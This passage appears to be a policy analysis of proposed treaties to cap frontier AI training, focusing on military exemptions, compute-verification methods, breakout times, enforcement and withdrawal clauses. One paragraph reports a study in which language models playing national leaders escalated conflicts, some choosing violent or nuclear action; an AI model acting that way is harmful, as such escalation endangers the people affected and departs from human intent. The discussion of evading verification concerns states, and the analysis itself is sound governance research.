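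Parties would also have 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into declared sites. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. At half their top speed in a low-precision format, they would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with a small undeclared cluster could therefore train a modest model, but training a forbidden one would be very slow.

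Neither draft exempts armed forces. Under Article IV, each party agrees not to train above the limits itself and not to let anyone in its jurisdiction do so. The first commitment covers a defence ministry like the rest of the government. Both drafts resemble the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) in this respect, and the United States and China would have to give up more than any other country.

Two features could still favour the leading powers. Article IV allows exceptions for work such as medical technology and self-driving cars, and for "other activities" that the agency's director-general considers safe. Excepted work can exceed 10^24 FLOP, and the article doesn't rule out a military exception. In the book's draft, an exception needs two-thirds of a 15-member council. In Scher and colleagues' version, the technical body grants it unless the United States or China objects. The two countries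 could therefore allow exceptions for each other's armed forces if the director-general, whom they appoint, agreed.

The drafts also let everyone keep their existing models. A state whose companies or armed forces had the best models when the treaty took effect could keep running them under supervision, and Article XIII would not require it to share them. Other states could not lawfully catch up by training their own. This somewhat resembles the NPT's 1967 cut-off date, although under the drafts no state could use its privilege to build anything stronger.

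Hatz (2025), *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. They expect rivals to see any AI scheme that locks in one country's lead as unfair. Scher and colleagues count the loss of the US lead among their plan's drawbacks for the United States. The same plan could fit both descriptions, since the leading country would keep its current models but lose the chance to pull further ahead.

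### Who would run the agreement

The drafts differ most in governance. The book's draft creates an International Superintelligence Agency in which every party has one vote at an annual conference. The five permanent members of the Security Council always hold five of the executive council's 15 seats, and the other ten go to elected members from different regions. No council member has a veto, and a majority can approve a challenge inspection, so the five could not block one that the other ten supported.

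Amending the main text is harder because every party must accept the change, so the smallest member can block it as easily as the United States can. The NPT is much less equal, since only some states have such a veto.

Scher and colleagues replace this with an executive council that starts with two members, the United States and China. The council decides by consensus and can amend the agreement without the other parties' votes. The other parties may make nonbinding recommendations. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP anywhere in the world need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Both governments also receive everything the technical body learns, unfiltered.

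The paper defends this as reflecting "underlying geopolitical realities", because no agreement could work without these two states and a small council can respond faster. The council can also add members later. A commentary compares the council to the IAEA's board, but that board is far larger and has no vetoes.

Scher and colleagues took the idea of challenge inspections from the CWC, but theirs require the council's consensus, so the United States and China could each refuse one on its own territory. No member of the CWC's council has such a veto. The proposal in effect gives two founders the power that the US Congress claimed for the president in 1998.

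However, the arrangement is fairly equal between the United States and China. Each would have inspectors at the other's larger training sites, and both would have the same veto. It resembles the superpower bargain that Coe and Vaynman found behind the NPT, except that both powers would also accept the ban themselves.

### Military data centres in the drafts

Both drafts require continuous monitoring of every declared site, and neither exempts military sites. But Article VII(5) lets the agency vary its methods based on a site's national security sensitivity. In Scher and colleagues' version, more sensitive sites might have more automated monitoring and "less extensive physical access for foreign inspectors".

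Scher and colleagues explain in their commentary that armed forces and intelligence agencies "may not want any monitoring of their data centers", some of which have far more than 16 H100s' worth of computing power for work unrelated to AI. Lighter inspection would make the agreement easier for them to accept. But Scher and colleagues say the agency would still have to confirm that nobody was using these sites for dangerous work, and they warn that different rules for different sites could damage the agreement if parties saw them as unfair.

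Another paragraph of the same article narrows this loophole. If the agency decides that it cannot tell what a site's chips are doing, the owner must switch them off and let inspectors confirm that they are off. Read literally, this rule applies to an army that restricts access too much. In the two-member version, however, the technical body would be giving this order to a government that can veto its decisions.

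The drafts also give armed forces an enforcement role. Article XII lets any party take "protective actions" against a state or group that is trying to build superintelligence, including cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes on its hardware. All parties have the same right, but few could use it against a distant country, and probably none could safely use it against the United States or China.

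### Company proposals and bills in Congress

In November 2026 the leaders of two of the largest AI companies proposed their own limits. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that companies agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one.

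Such limits restrict some military use without mentioning it, since a company cannot sell an army a model it has not trained. This matters more now because, as Csernatoni notes, OpenAI dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024, and defence contractors have since formed partnerships with several AI companies. But an agreement between companies would not bind a defence ministry that trained its own models or bought them from a company outside the agreement. A government might also press a company to exempt its armed forces.

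Three major bills on advanced AI were before the US Congress in early December 2026. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast AI's abilities grow.

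How much military work these bills would cover depends on their definitions. A rule about releasing models might not cover one that a company built for the Pentagon and delivered to nobody else, and a rule about developers might not cover a government laboratory. The choice of regulator is another difficulty, because the Commerce Department and the Pentagon both answer to the president, who could settle a dispute in the Pentagon's favour. No American law can limit the Chinese army, so even a strict one would bind the United States but not its main rival.

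| Text | Whom it limits | Whom it inspects | Who governs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Civilian AI; all members' armed forces are exempt | Companies and civilian users | EU and national authorities |
| Council of Europe convention | Governments and, more loosely, companies; defence is outside | Nobody | The parties together |
| Declarations on military AI | Armed forces of states that sign, without legal force | Nobody | No permanent body |
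| Binding treaty on autonomous weapons (blocked in 2026) | All parties' armed forces | Not settled | Talks by consensus |
| MIRI: the book's draft | Everyone, including armed forces | Everyone, more lightly at sensitive sites | 15 members; five permanent seats |
| MIRI: Scher and colleagues | Everyone, including armed forces | Everyone, but the US and China can each block a challenge inspection | The US and China, each with a veto |
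| OpenAI leaders' proposal | Companies that agree | Companies would have to show safeguards | Not settled |
| Bills in Congress | AI companies; military reach depends on definitions | Companies | US Commerce Department |

### The case for leaving armed forces out

Defenders of exemptions argue that governments are more likely to accept rules that leave out their armed forces. EU governments regard national security as their own responsibility, and the AI Act would have had little chance of passing if it had challenged that. Scher and colleagues oppose an exemption, but they accept that the strongest military and economic powers will join an agreement only if it serves their security interests, and that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to accept a halt.

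Secrecy is another reason. A military data centre may hold war plans or intelligence alongside its AI work, and an inspector who checks the chips could learn about both. Coe and Vaynman identified this problem in older treaties, and it is one reason for Article VII(5).

The argument from deterrence is about what a state loses if it complies and its rival cheats. Csernatoni quotes Jen Easterly, then head of the US cybersecurity agency, who called AI the "most powerful weapon of our time". China's 2019 defence white paper also describes AI as vital to modernising its army. Governments that believe this have good reason to fear that loss. Some strategists would rely on deterrence instead of a treaty. Hatz describes a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each power holds back from seeking dominance because its rivals could sabotage its AI infrastructure.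 Armed forces would need good cyber weapons for this, and they might want advanced AI to build them.

### The case for including them

Scher and colleagues argue that a superintelligence built "by anyone, anywhere" could kill everyone, so exempting even one laboratory would defeat the purpose of an agreement. A government could also easily abuse a military exemption by moving a forbidden training run from a company to its defence ministry.

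The European rules still protect consumers from poorly tested civilian AI systems even if an army uses a poorly tested one. A limit on training has no such partial benefit if the largest training runs simply continue under military control, and this is the main difference between the two. In the terms of the prisoner's dilemma, a general military exemption spares every state the sucker's payoff, but it also denies them the reward for mutual restraint and leaves them racing.

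Csernatoni rejects the exclusion even for the EU's more modest purposes. She argues that national rules are not enough because the effects of military AI cross borders, and that the same technology has civilian and military uses, which are hard to separate. She also cites the European Defence Fund as evidence that member states can already cooperate on defence, but this evidence is rather weak, since paying for weapons together is much easier than accepting limits on them.

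Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, think armed forces need limits because they may be the most dangerous users of AI. They cite an experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which five language models played the leaders of imaginary countries. All five tended to escalate conflicts, sometimes suddenly, and most chose violent or even nuclear action in rare cases. A later study of 12 models had similar results. Newer models have replaced all of these, and an imaginary crisis is a poor guide to how an army would use AI under human command. Fujimoto and Benz doubt that governments are ready for arms control on AI, and mention voluntary transparency measures as a possible alternative for now.

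The two sides are closer than they seem on military use of today's models. The MIRI drafts restrict training and research, not military use as such, so armed forces could keep these models and use them under supervision, even in weapons. An army would therefore not have to disarm as the CWC's founders did, but it would have to give up the prospect of much more powerful AI and trust that its rivals had done the same.

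## How a limit on military AI could be checked and how it could fail

Whether armed forces would trust each other to stop training more powerful AI depends largely on what outsiders could check. A military exemption would make most of the checking pointless, because a single exempt data centre could complete in days the training that the MIRI drafts are meant to prevent anyone from doing.

### What one exempt site could do

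The drafts cap a training run at 10^24 FLOP, or floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps that chips perform during training, and leave groups of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored. Scher and colleagues define one H100-equivalent as 989 trillion operations per second, the top speed of a single Nvidia H100 chip. Real training is slower, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. At 40 percent of top speed,

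training time in seconds = FLOP ÷ (number of chips × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4).

At this rate, sixteen chips perform about 6.3 × 10^15 operations per second, so they need about 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or five years, to reach 10^24 FLOP. Ten thousand chips perform about 4 × 10^18 operations per second, so they need about 250,000 seconds, or just under three days. The same formula gives the other times in the table.

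| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^23 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6 months | 5 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |
| 100,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |

On the more optimistic assumptions behind Scher and colleagues' two-year estimate for 16 chips, 10,000 would need little more than a day.

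Ten thousand H100s would have cost roughly $300 million in 2025, which a large defence ministry could afford. The drafts' limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models may matter most to an army. With those chips, an army could further train a model that a company had trained before the agreement and reach the limit in seven hours.

An exemption would also become more dangerous over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. If that continued, a job that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 370 in three years and 41 in five. The drafts therefore restrict research into more efficient training, but an exempt military laboratory could continue it.

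### Tracing chips and finding data centres

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that a country's declared computing follows the rules, and that the country has no undeclared computing, either inside known data centres or in hidden ones. A country that wants to cheat will exploit the weakest check, so the system is only about as strong as that check. A military exemption would be a permanent gap that a country could use without having to hide it.

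The easiest place to start checking a limit on military AI is the chip factory. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them, and three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could record each new chip at the factory and follow it to a declared data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for such chips is infeasible today because it would be too large and complex. But an army could still get chips from a known factory in its own country, and China has a growing chip industry, so inspectors would have to watch factories there too.

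Chips that companies have already sold are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite counts by the research group Epoch AI, which linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI traced only about 15 percent of the total to specific buildings, though it searched only for large sites. A hidden site with 10,000 chips would need about one in every 2,000 of the world's leading AI chips.

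Countries would also have to declare their data centres. In Scher and colleagues' draft, each party updates its list of sites and chips at least every 90 days and gives two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips. If the United States and China both approve a challenge inspection, the host must open the site within 24 hours, much sooner than the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) requires. No country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

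Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s, mainly by their cooling equipment. Smaller ones look more like ordinary buildings, so a site with 1,000 chips could escape notice from above and still perform 10^24 FLOP in a month. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the computing needed for a violation falls, finding hidden chips is the first part of verification to fail. They assess only technical feasibility, not whether a government would let inspectors in, which is the main difficulty with military sites.

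### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors have found the chips, they need to know what the chips are doing. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, three of them technical. Each layer could in principle detect violations on its own.

The first uses security features inside the chips. A chip that runs only approved system software could sign a record of the code and data that produced each model. This would give inspectors the clearest view, but they would have to trust hardware that a rival may have designed or tampered with. Such features have a poor record. In 2020, for example, a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. If the features in existing chips proved inadequate, replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

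Another layer uses network taps, which copy a random sample of the data passing between chips. Inspectors compare the sample with what the owner says the chips were doing. The remaining technical layer uses sensors that measure power, heat and other physical signs. Inspectors also rerun random parts of a declared training run on computers they trust, to see whether they get similar results. Inspectors could add some taps and sensors to existing data centres, but researchers have yet to solve several problems, including how to spot data designed to fool the tests.

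Small gaps in inspectors' accounting matter because 1 percent of the work at a site with 100,000 chips equals the work of 1,000 chips, which could reach 10^24 FLOP in a month. Baker and colleagues designed their system to catch larger violations, involving thousands of chips over several months. Running 2,000 H100s for two months would perform about four times the MIRI limit, so enforcing that limit would require more precise methods than theirs.

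*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware methods and finds that the ones a treaty most needs are the least developed. For example, meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to become widespread. Software can already recognise AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but only when the owner cooperates. Nobody has systematically tested it against an owner who disguises the work.

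### Spies, interviews and whistleblowers

The other three layers depend on people. National intelligence agencies can use informants, intercepted messages and hacking without the host's permission. Smaller countries could rely on the United States and China to watch each other. Inspectors could interview staff and look for inconsistencies. Whistleblowers could report violations through protected channels, and Scher and colleagues' draft requires parties to offer them and their families asylum or similar protection.

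These methods are the closest to ready because they need no new technology. Training a leading model also involves many people who might disclose what they know. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's paper on Gemini lists 1,254. The number of people involved may fall as AI does more of the work.

Relying on insiders to expose violations is risky. The Soviet biological weapons programme had tens of thousands of staff and still expanded for about 16 years before Pasechnik defected. Armed forces can vet their staff, keep teams small and punish leaks severely, and a secret military AI training run might need only a few hundred people.

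| Method | Readiness | Difficulty at a military site |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing new chips | Feasible now if governments and factories cooperate | An army may have its own domestic supplier |
| Declaring and inspecting data centres | Usable now for large sites | Inspectors may see unrelated secrets |
| Security features in chips | Some exist, but not secure enough | The host may control the chips' design and surroundings |
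| Network taps | Research | The host may fear spying or sabotage |
| Sensors and repeated training runs | Research, though basic power meters exist | Readings may reveal when a force is busy |
| National intelligence | In use | The host's counter-intelligence is strong |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Usable soon | Staff face vetting and secrecy laws |

### When the site belongs to an army

Secrecy is the most obvious obstacle. For training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, Scher and colleagues' draft requires the owner to give inspectors supervised access to all the code and data. That might expose a company's trade secrets, but an army's data could include satellite images of targets, intercepted messages or recordings of an enemy submarine. The United States and China would each have inspectors at the other's site. Even if the inspectors copied nothing, they could learn which targets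 interested the army and how it had collected the data.

An army would also use many of its chips to run models rather than train them, and might have them sorting drone footage or translating intercepts around the clock. With the training methods of 2025, chips need to exchange far more data to train a model than to run one, so inspectors could limit a site to running models by requiring slow connections between its chips. But inspectors cannot tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as simulations, by power use alone, and an army might refuse to explain what it was simulating.

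Rules on how armies use their existing models would be much harder to check than a limit on training. Baker and colleagues note that a small operation running a model could go undetected within the sensors' margin of error and would involve few people. A narrow military task may also need only a small model, whose training might never come near the limit. A treaty could therefore restrain the development of more powerful models while doing little to prevent a drone from choosing its own target.

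Inspection can also make a military site easier to attack. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a rival could use declarations of data centres to choose targets, but reply that Washington and Moscow told each other where their nuclear bases were. That precedent is only partly reassuring, because each could still retaliate with weapons that would survive an attack, including missiles on submarines. Data centres are large buildings that depend on outside power and cooling, and an army that relied on a few of them for intelligence or command could lose much of its ability to fight in one strike.

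Some of this vulnerability is deliberate in the MIRI plan. Scher and colleagues want chips concentrated in declared sites partly so that other countries could disable them if a party tried to build superintelligence. This would also help a rival disable them for any other reason, a risk many governments would probably take seriously after the attacks on Iran's safeguarded nuclear sites. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security is therefore unusually severe here.

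### Showing inspectors less

One answer is to separate the work inspectors need to see from other work. In their draft, Scher and colleagues already ask parties to avoid keeping AI chips alongside unrelated computers. They compare this with the 1991 START treaty, which kept long-range missiles away from space-launch sites to make monitoring easier. An army could put its AI-training chips in an inspected building and run its command systems on ordinary computers elsewhere.

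That would work for older command systems but not for intelligence work that needs AI chips to run models. An army might put those chips in a separate building with slow connections. Inspectors could check and seal the cables before any secret data arrived, then return later to check the seals. This would reveal little about the army's work, but it would fail if someone found a good way to train models over slow connections. Baker and colleagues report growing success with training spread across many smaller sites, and the MIRI drafts restrict research into such methods.

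Inspectors can also accept much less information. In one arrangement that Baker and colleagues describe, the inspecting side supplies and guards the computers that run its tests, while the host controls the room, blocks radio signals and checks people as they leave. The host loads its model, code and data, and the inspectors' tests return only a short answer, such as pass or fail. The UK's AI Security Institute has worked with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to pilot a related technology for testing AI models confidentially.

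This would protect the contents of a military model fairly well, but the test covers only what the host loads. An army could submit a permitted model and keep a forbidden one elsewhere on the site. Inspectors would therefore also need to account for every chip there, perhaps through power readings, but those could reveal when the army was unusually busy. Delaying the readings or reporting only totals would reduce this risk, though it would also give a cheating army more time.

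The British practice inspections for the CWC are somewhat encouraging, but those inspectors were looking for physical signs of chemicals. An army can cover a document or a piece of equipment for an afternoon, but it cannot easily switch off its intelligence computers whenever inspectors need to check them.

Separate buildings and limited tests at large training sites could probably give rivals reasonable confidence that the limit is being kept, once the technology matures. Slow connections and sealed cables look more practical than close inspection for intelligence and command centres full of AI chips. Neither approach would work if armed forces could declare any building too sensitive to enter.

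### How fast a party could break out

A party could also stop hiding its violations and expel the inspectors. Breakout time is how long it would then need to build what the agreement forbids. A government with 100,000 H100s already in place could pass 10^24 FLOP in seven hours and reach 10^26 in a month.

To build superintelligence, a state that passed the limit might still need much longer than a month, better algorithms, or researchers who had since changed careers. But other governments would not know how close it was and might feel they had to act within days.

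Scher and colleagues considered having the world's AI chips and chip factories destroyed, after which a cheat might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using today's AI, and because they think monitoring and a credible threat of force would be enough. Exempting armed forces would considerably weaken the case for keeping the chips, because those forces would already have working chips, trained staff and secret buildings, and could start a forbidden training run without expelling any inspectors.

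The speed of AI training weakens the earlier argument about reciprocity, because a rival's threat to retaliate later is useless if one undetected success gives the cheat a lasting advantage. Governments that expect such an advantage need to detect violations before training is complete, whereas for a chemical stockpile an inspection months later may be enough.

### Who would enforce the limit against a great power

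The council in Scher and colleagues' draft could not formally find the United States or China in violation without that country's consent, because both countries must agree to its decisions. Other countries could still impose sanctions, though neither economy is easy to isolate. The draft also permits military strikes, but bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed state could start a war far worse than most treaty violations.

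In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes that the members of NATO and China join an agreement and that none of them can switch off another's AI. Under those assumptions, he expects great powers to comply mainly because a violation would damage their reputation. Earlier treaties suggest that concern for reputation is a weak restraint. The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention for 17 years, and Russia has admitted nothing in response to the accusations over Salisbury and Ukraine.

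The more convincing threat is that the rival would also resume training. That threat works only if both countries have stopped training and still have chips, which is a reason to set an equal limit and not destroy all the hardware. It would not deter a government that thought it could finish first.

Scher and colleagues suggest building enforcement into the chips themselves. They say the United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chips, or make new chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. This would make punishment quick and avoid bombing. However, Ansari counts enforcement built into chips among the least mature methods, and an army seems unlikely to run its intelligence systems on chips that its main rival could switch off. Requiring several countries to approve a shutdown would reduce the danger of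 abuse, but it would slow the response and give the violator's allies a chance to block it.

### How an agreement might end

Finke compared the exit clauses of earlier treaties and found none that specified when the whole treaty should end because it had served its purpose. The clauses mostly deal with a member that wants to leave early. He thinks an AI agreement needs more, because a fixed limit on computing could outlast the danger or block valuable uses. He recommends a first term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. The conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it.

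A fixed term might persuade governments to join a limit they would never accept permanently, but it would also encourage companies and armed forces to prepare for its expiry. They could collect data and plan large training runs to start as soon as the limit ended. The first term of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) gave non-nuclear states some influence over the nuclear powers. Under Finke's plan, great powers could use the deadline too, since one that wanted to resume training could refuse an extension.

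Finke also recommends letting a party withdraw after four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, such as a country outside the agreement buying enough chips to catch up with its members. The fastest-built leading data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond before the outsider was ready. But the notice period offers less protection against a member that leaves, because its data centres already exist and could start a large run the day its obligations end.

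The draft by Scher and colleagues is much stricter. A departing country must give 12 months' notice and, before leaving, hand over its larger groups of chips and its advanced chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable. It could also still face military action if it later tried to build superintelligence. This closes the gap in Finke's plan on paper, but a great power that had decided to race would be more likely to cheat or ignore the clause than to surrender its chips first. The strict rules would mainly bind weaker countries, so they would be less equal in practice than they look.

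Finke says he would leave out the right to withdraw if no outsider could catch up, partly because of the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. That is an odd example, since the treaty allowed parties to withdraw and ended because Japan did. Ukraine's attempt to suspend the landmine ban also suggests that a government that believes its survival is threatened may stop complying whether or not the treaty lets it leave.

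### Where the comparison with weapons breaks down

Like nuclear material, AI chips are scarce, hard to make and possible to count, and a large training site uses a lot of power. These traits would help inspectors, but counting chips or operations does not measure the danger itself. Training with 10^24 FLOP may produce a harmless model with one algorithm and a dangerous model with a later one, whereas a nuclear warhead remains a nuclear warhead from year to year. The parties would therefore have to keep revising the limit, and they could disagree each time.

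Fujimoto and Benz draw a similar contrast with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Inspectors had to distinguish two Soviet missiles that looked alike, only one of which was banned. They could tell them apart by radiation because the missiles carried different warheads. No comparable test shows in advance what an AI model might do. Researchers are developing methods to understand models' internal workings, but Fujimoto and Benz doubt that these methods can yet produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

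AI is also useful in almost every field. The CWC's founders could destroy nerve gas without giving up fertiliser or medicine, but a training limit would hold back future models that might help hospitals as well as armies, so governments would lose economic growth along with military strength. AI's wide usefulness also makes an exemption harder to contain, because the same model could plan supply routes for both a company and an army.

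Gas and germ weapons had already disappointed many generals by the time they were banned, whereas AI's military value is rising. The nearest precedent may be the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union restricted current and future defences against long-range missiles. It lasted thirty years, until the United States left in 2002, saying that the treaty kept it from defending itself against missile attacks by terrorists or hostile states. A limit on military AI could likewise hold for decades and then fail when one party found a use for the technology that it was no longer willing to forgo.

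Superintelligence might kill the people who built it, whereas a secret stock of nerve gas mainly endangers others. This is the most hopeful difference between the two, because a government has much less reason to cheat if it believes that a forbidden model could destroy its own country.

The earlier prisoner's dilemma payoffs can illustrate this. A state gets 5 by building alone, 3 if both sides comply, 1 if both build and 0 if only its rival builds. If building also carries a probability p of a catastrophe worth −100 to everyone, then building while the rival complies is worth 5(1 − p) − 100p, or 5 − 105p. This is less than the 3 from complying whenever p is above about 2 percent. Scher and colleagues say that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10 percent, which would make building worth −5.5. The payoffs are invented, but they show how even a fairly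 small risk can remove the temptation to cheat.

The risk of catastrophe does not remove a state's fear that its rival will cheat. If the rival is building anyway, and a second project does not make a catastrophe more likely, a state does better by building too, because it faces the same risk either way and avoids falling behind. Two governments that both took the danger seriously could therefore still race if neither could see what the other's armed forces were doing. They might also disagree about how large the danger is. A government that put it at 1 percent would still expect to gain from cheating in this example, and one that trusted its own engineers more than its rival's might think the risk was lower when it built the system itself.
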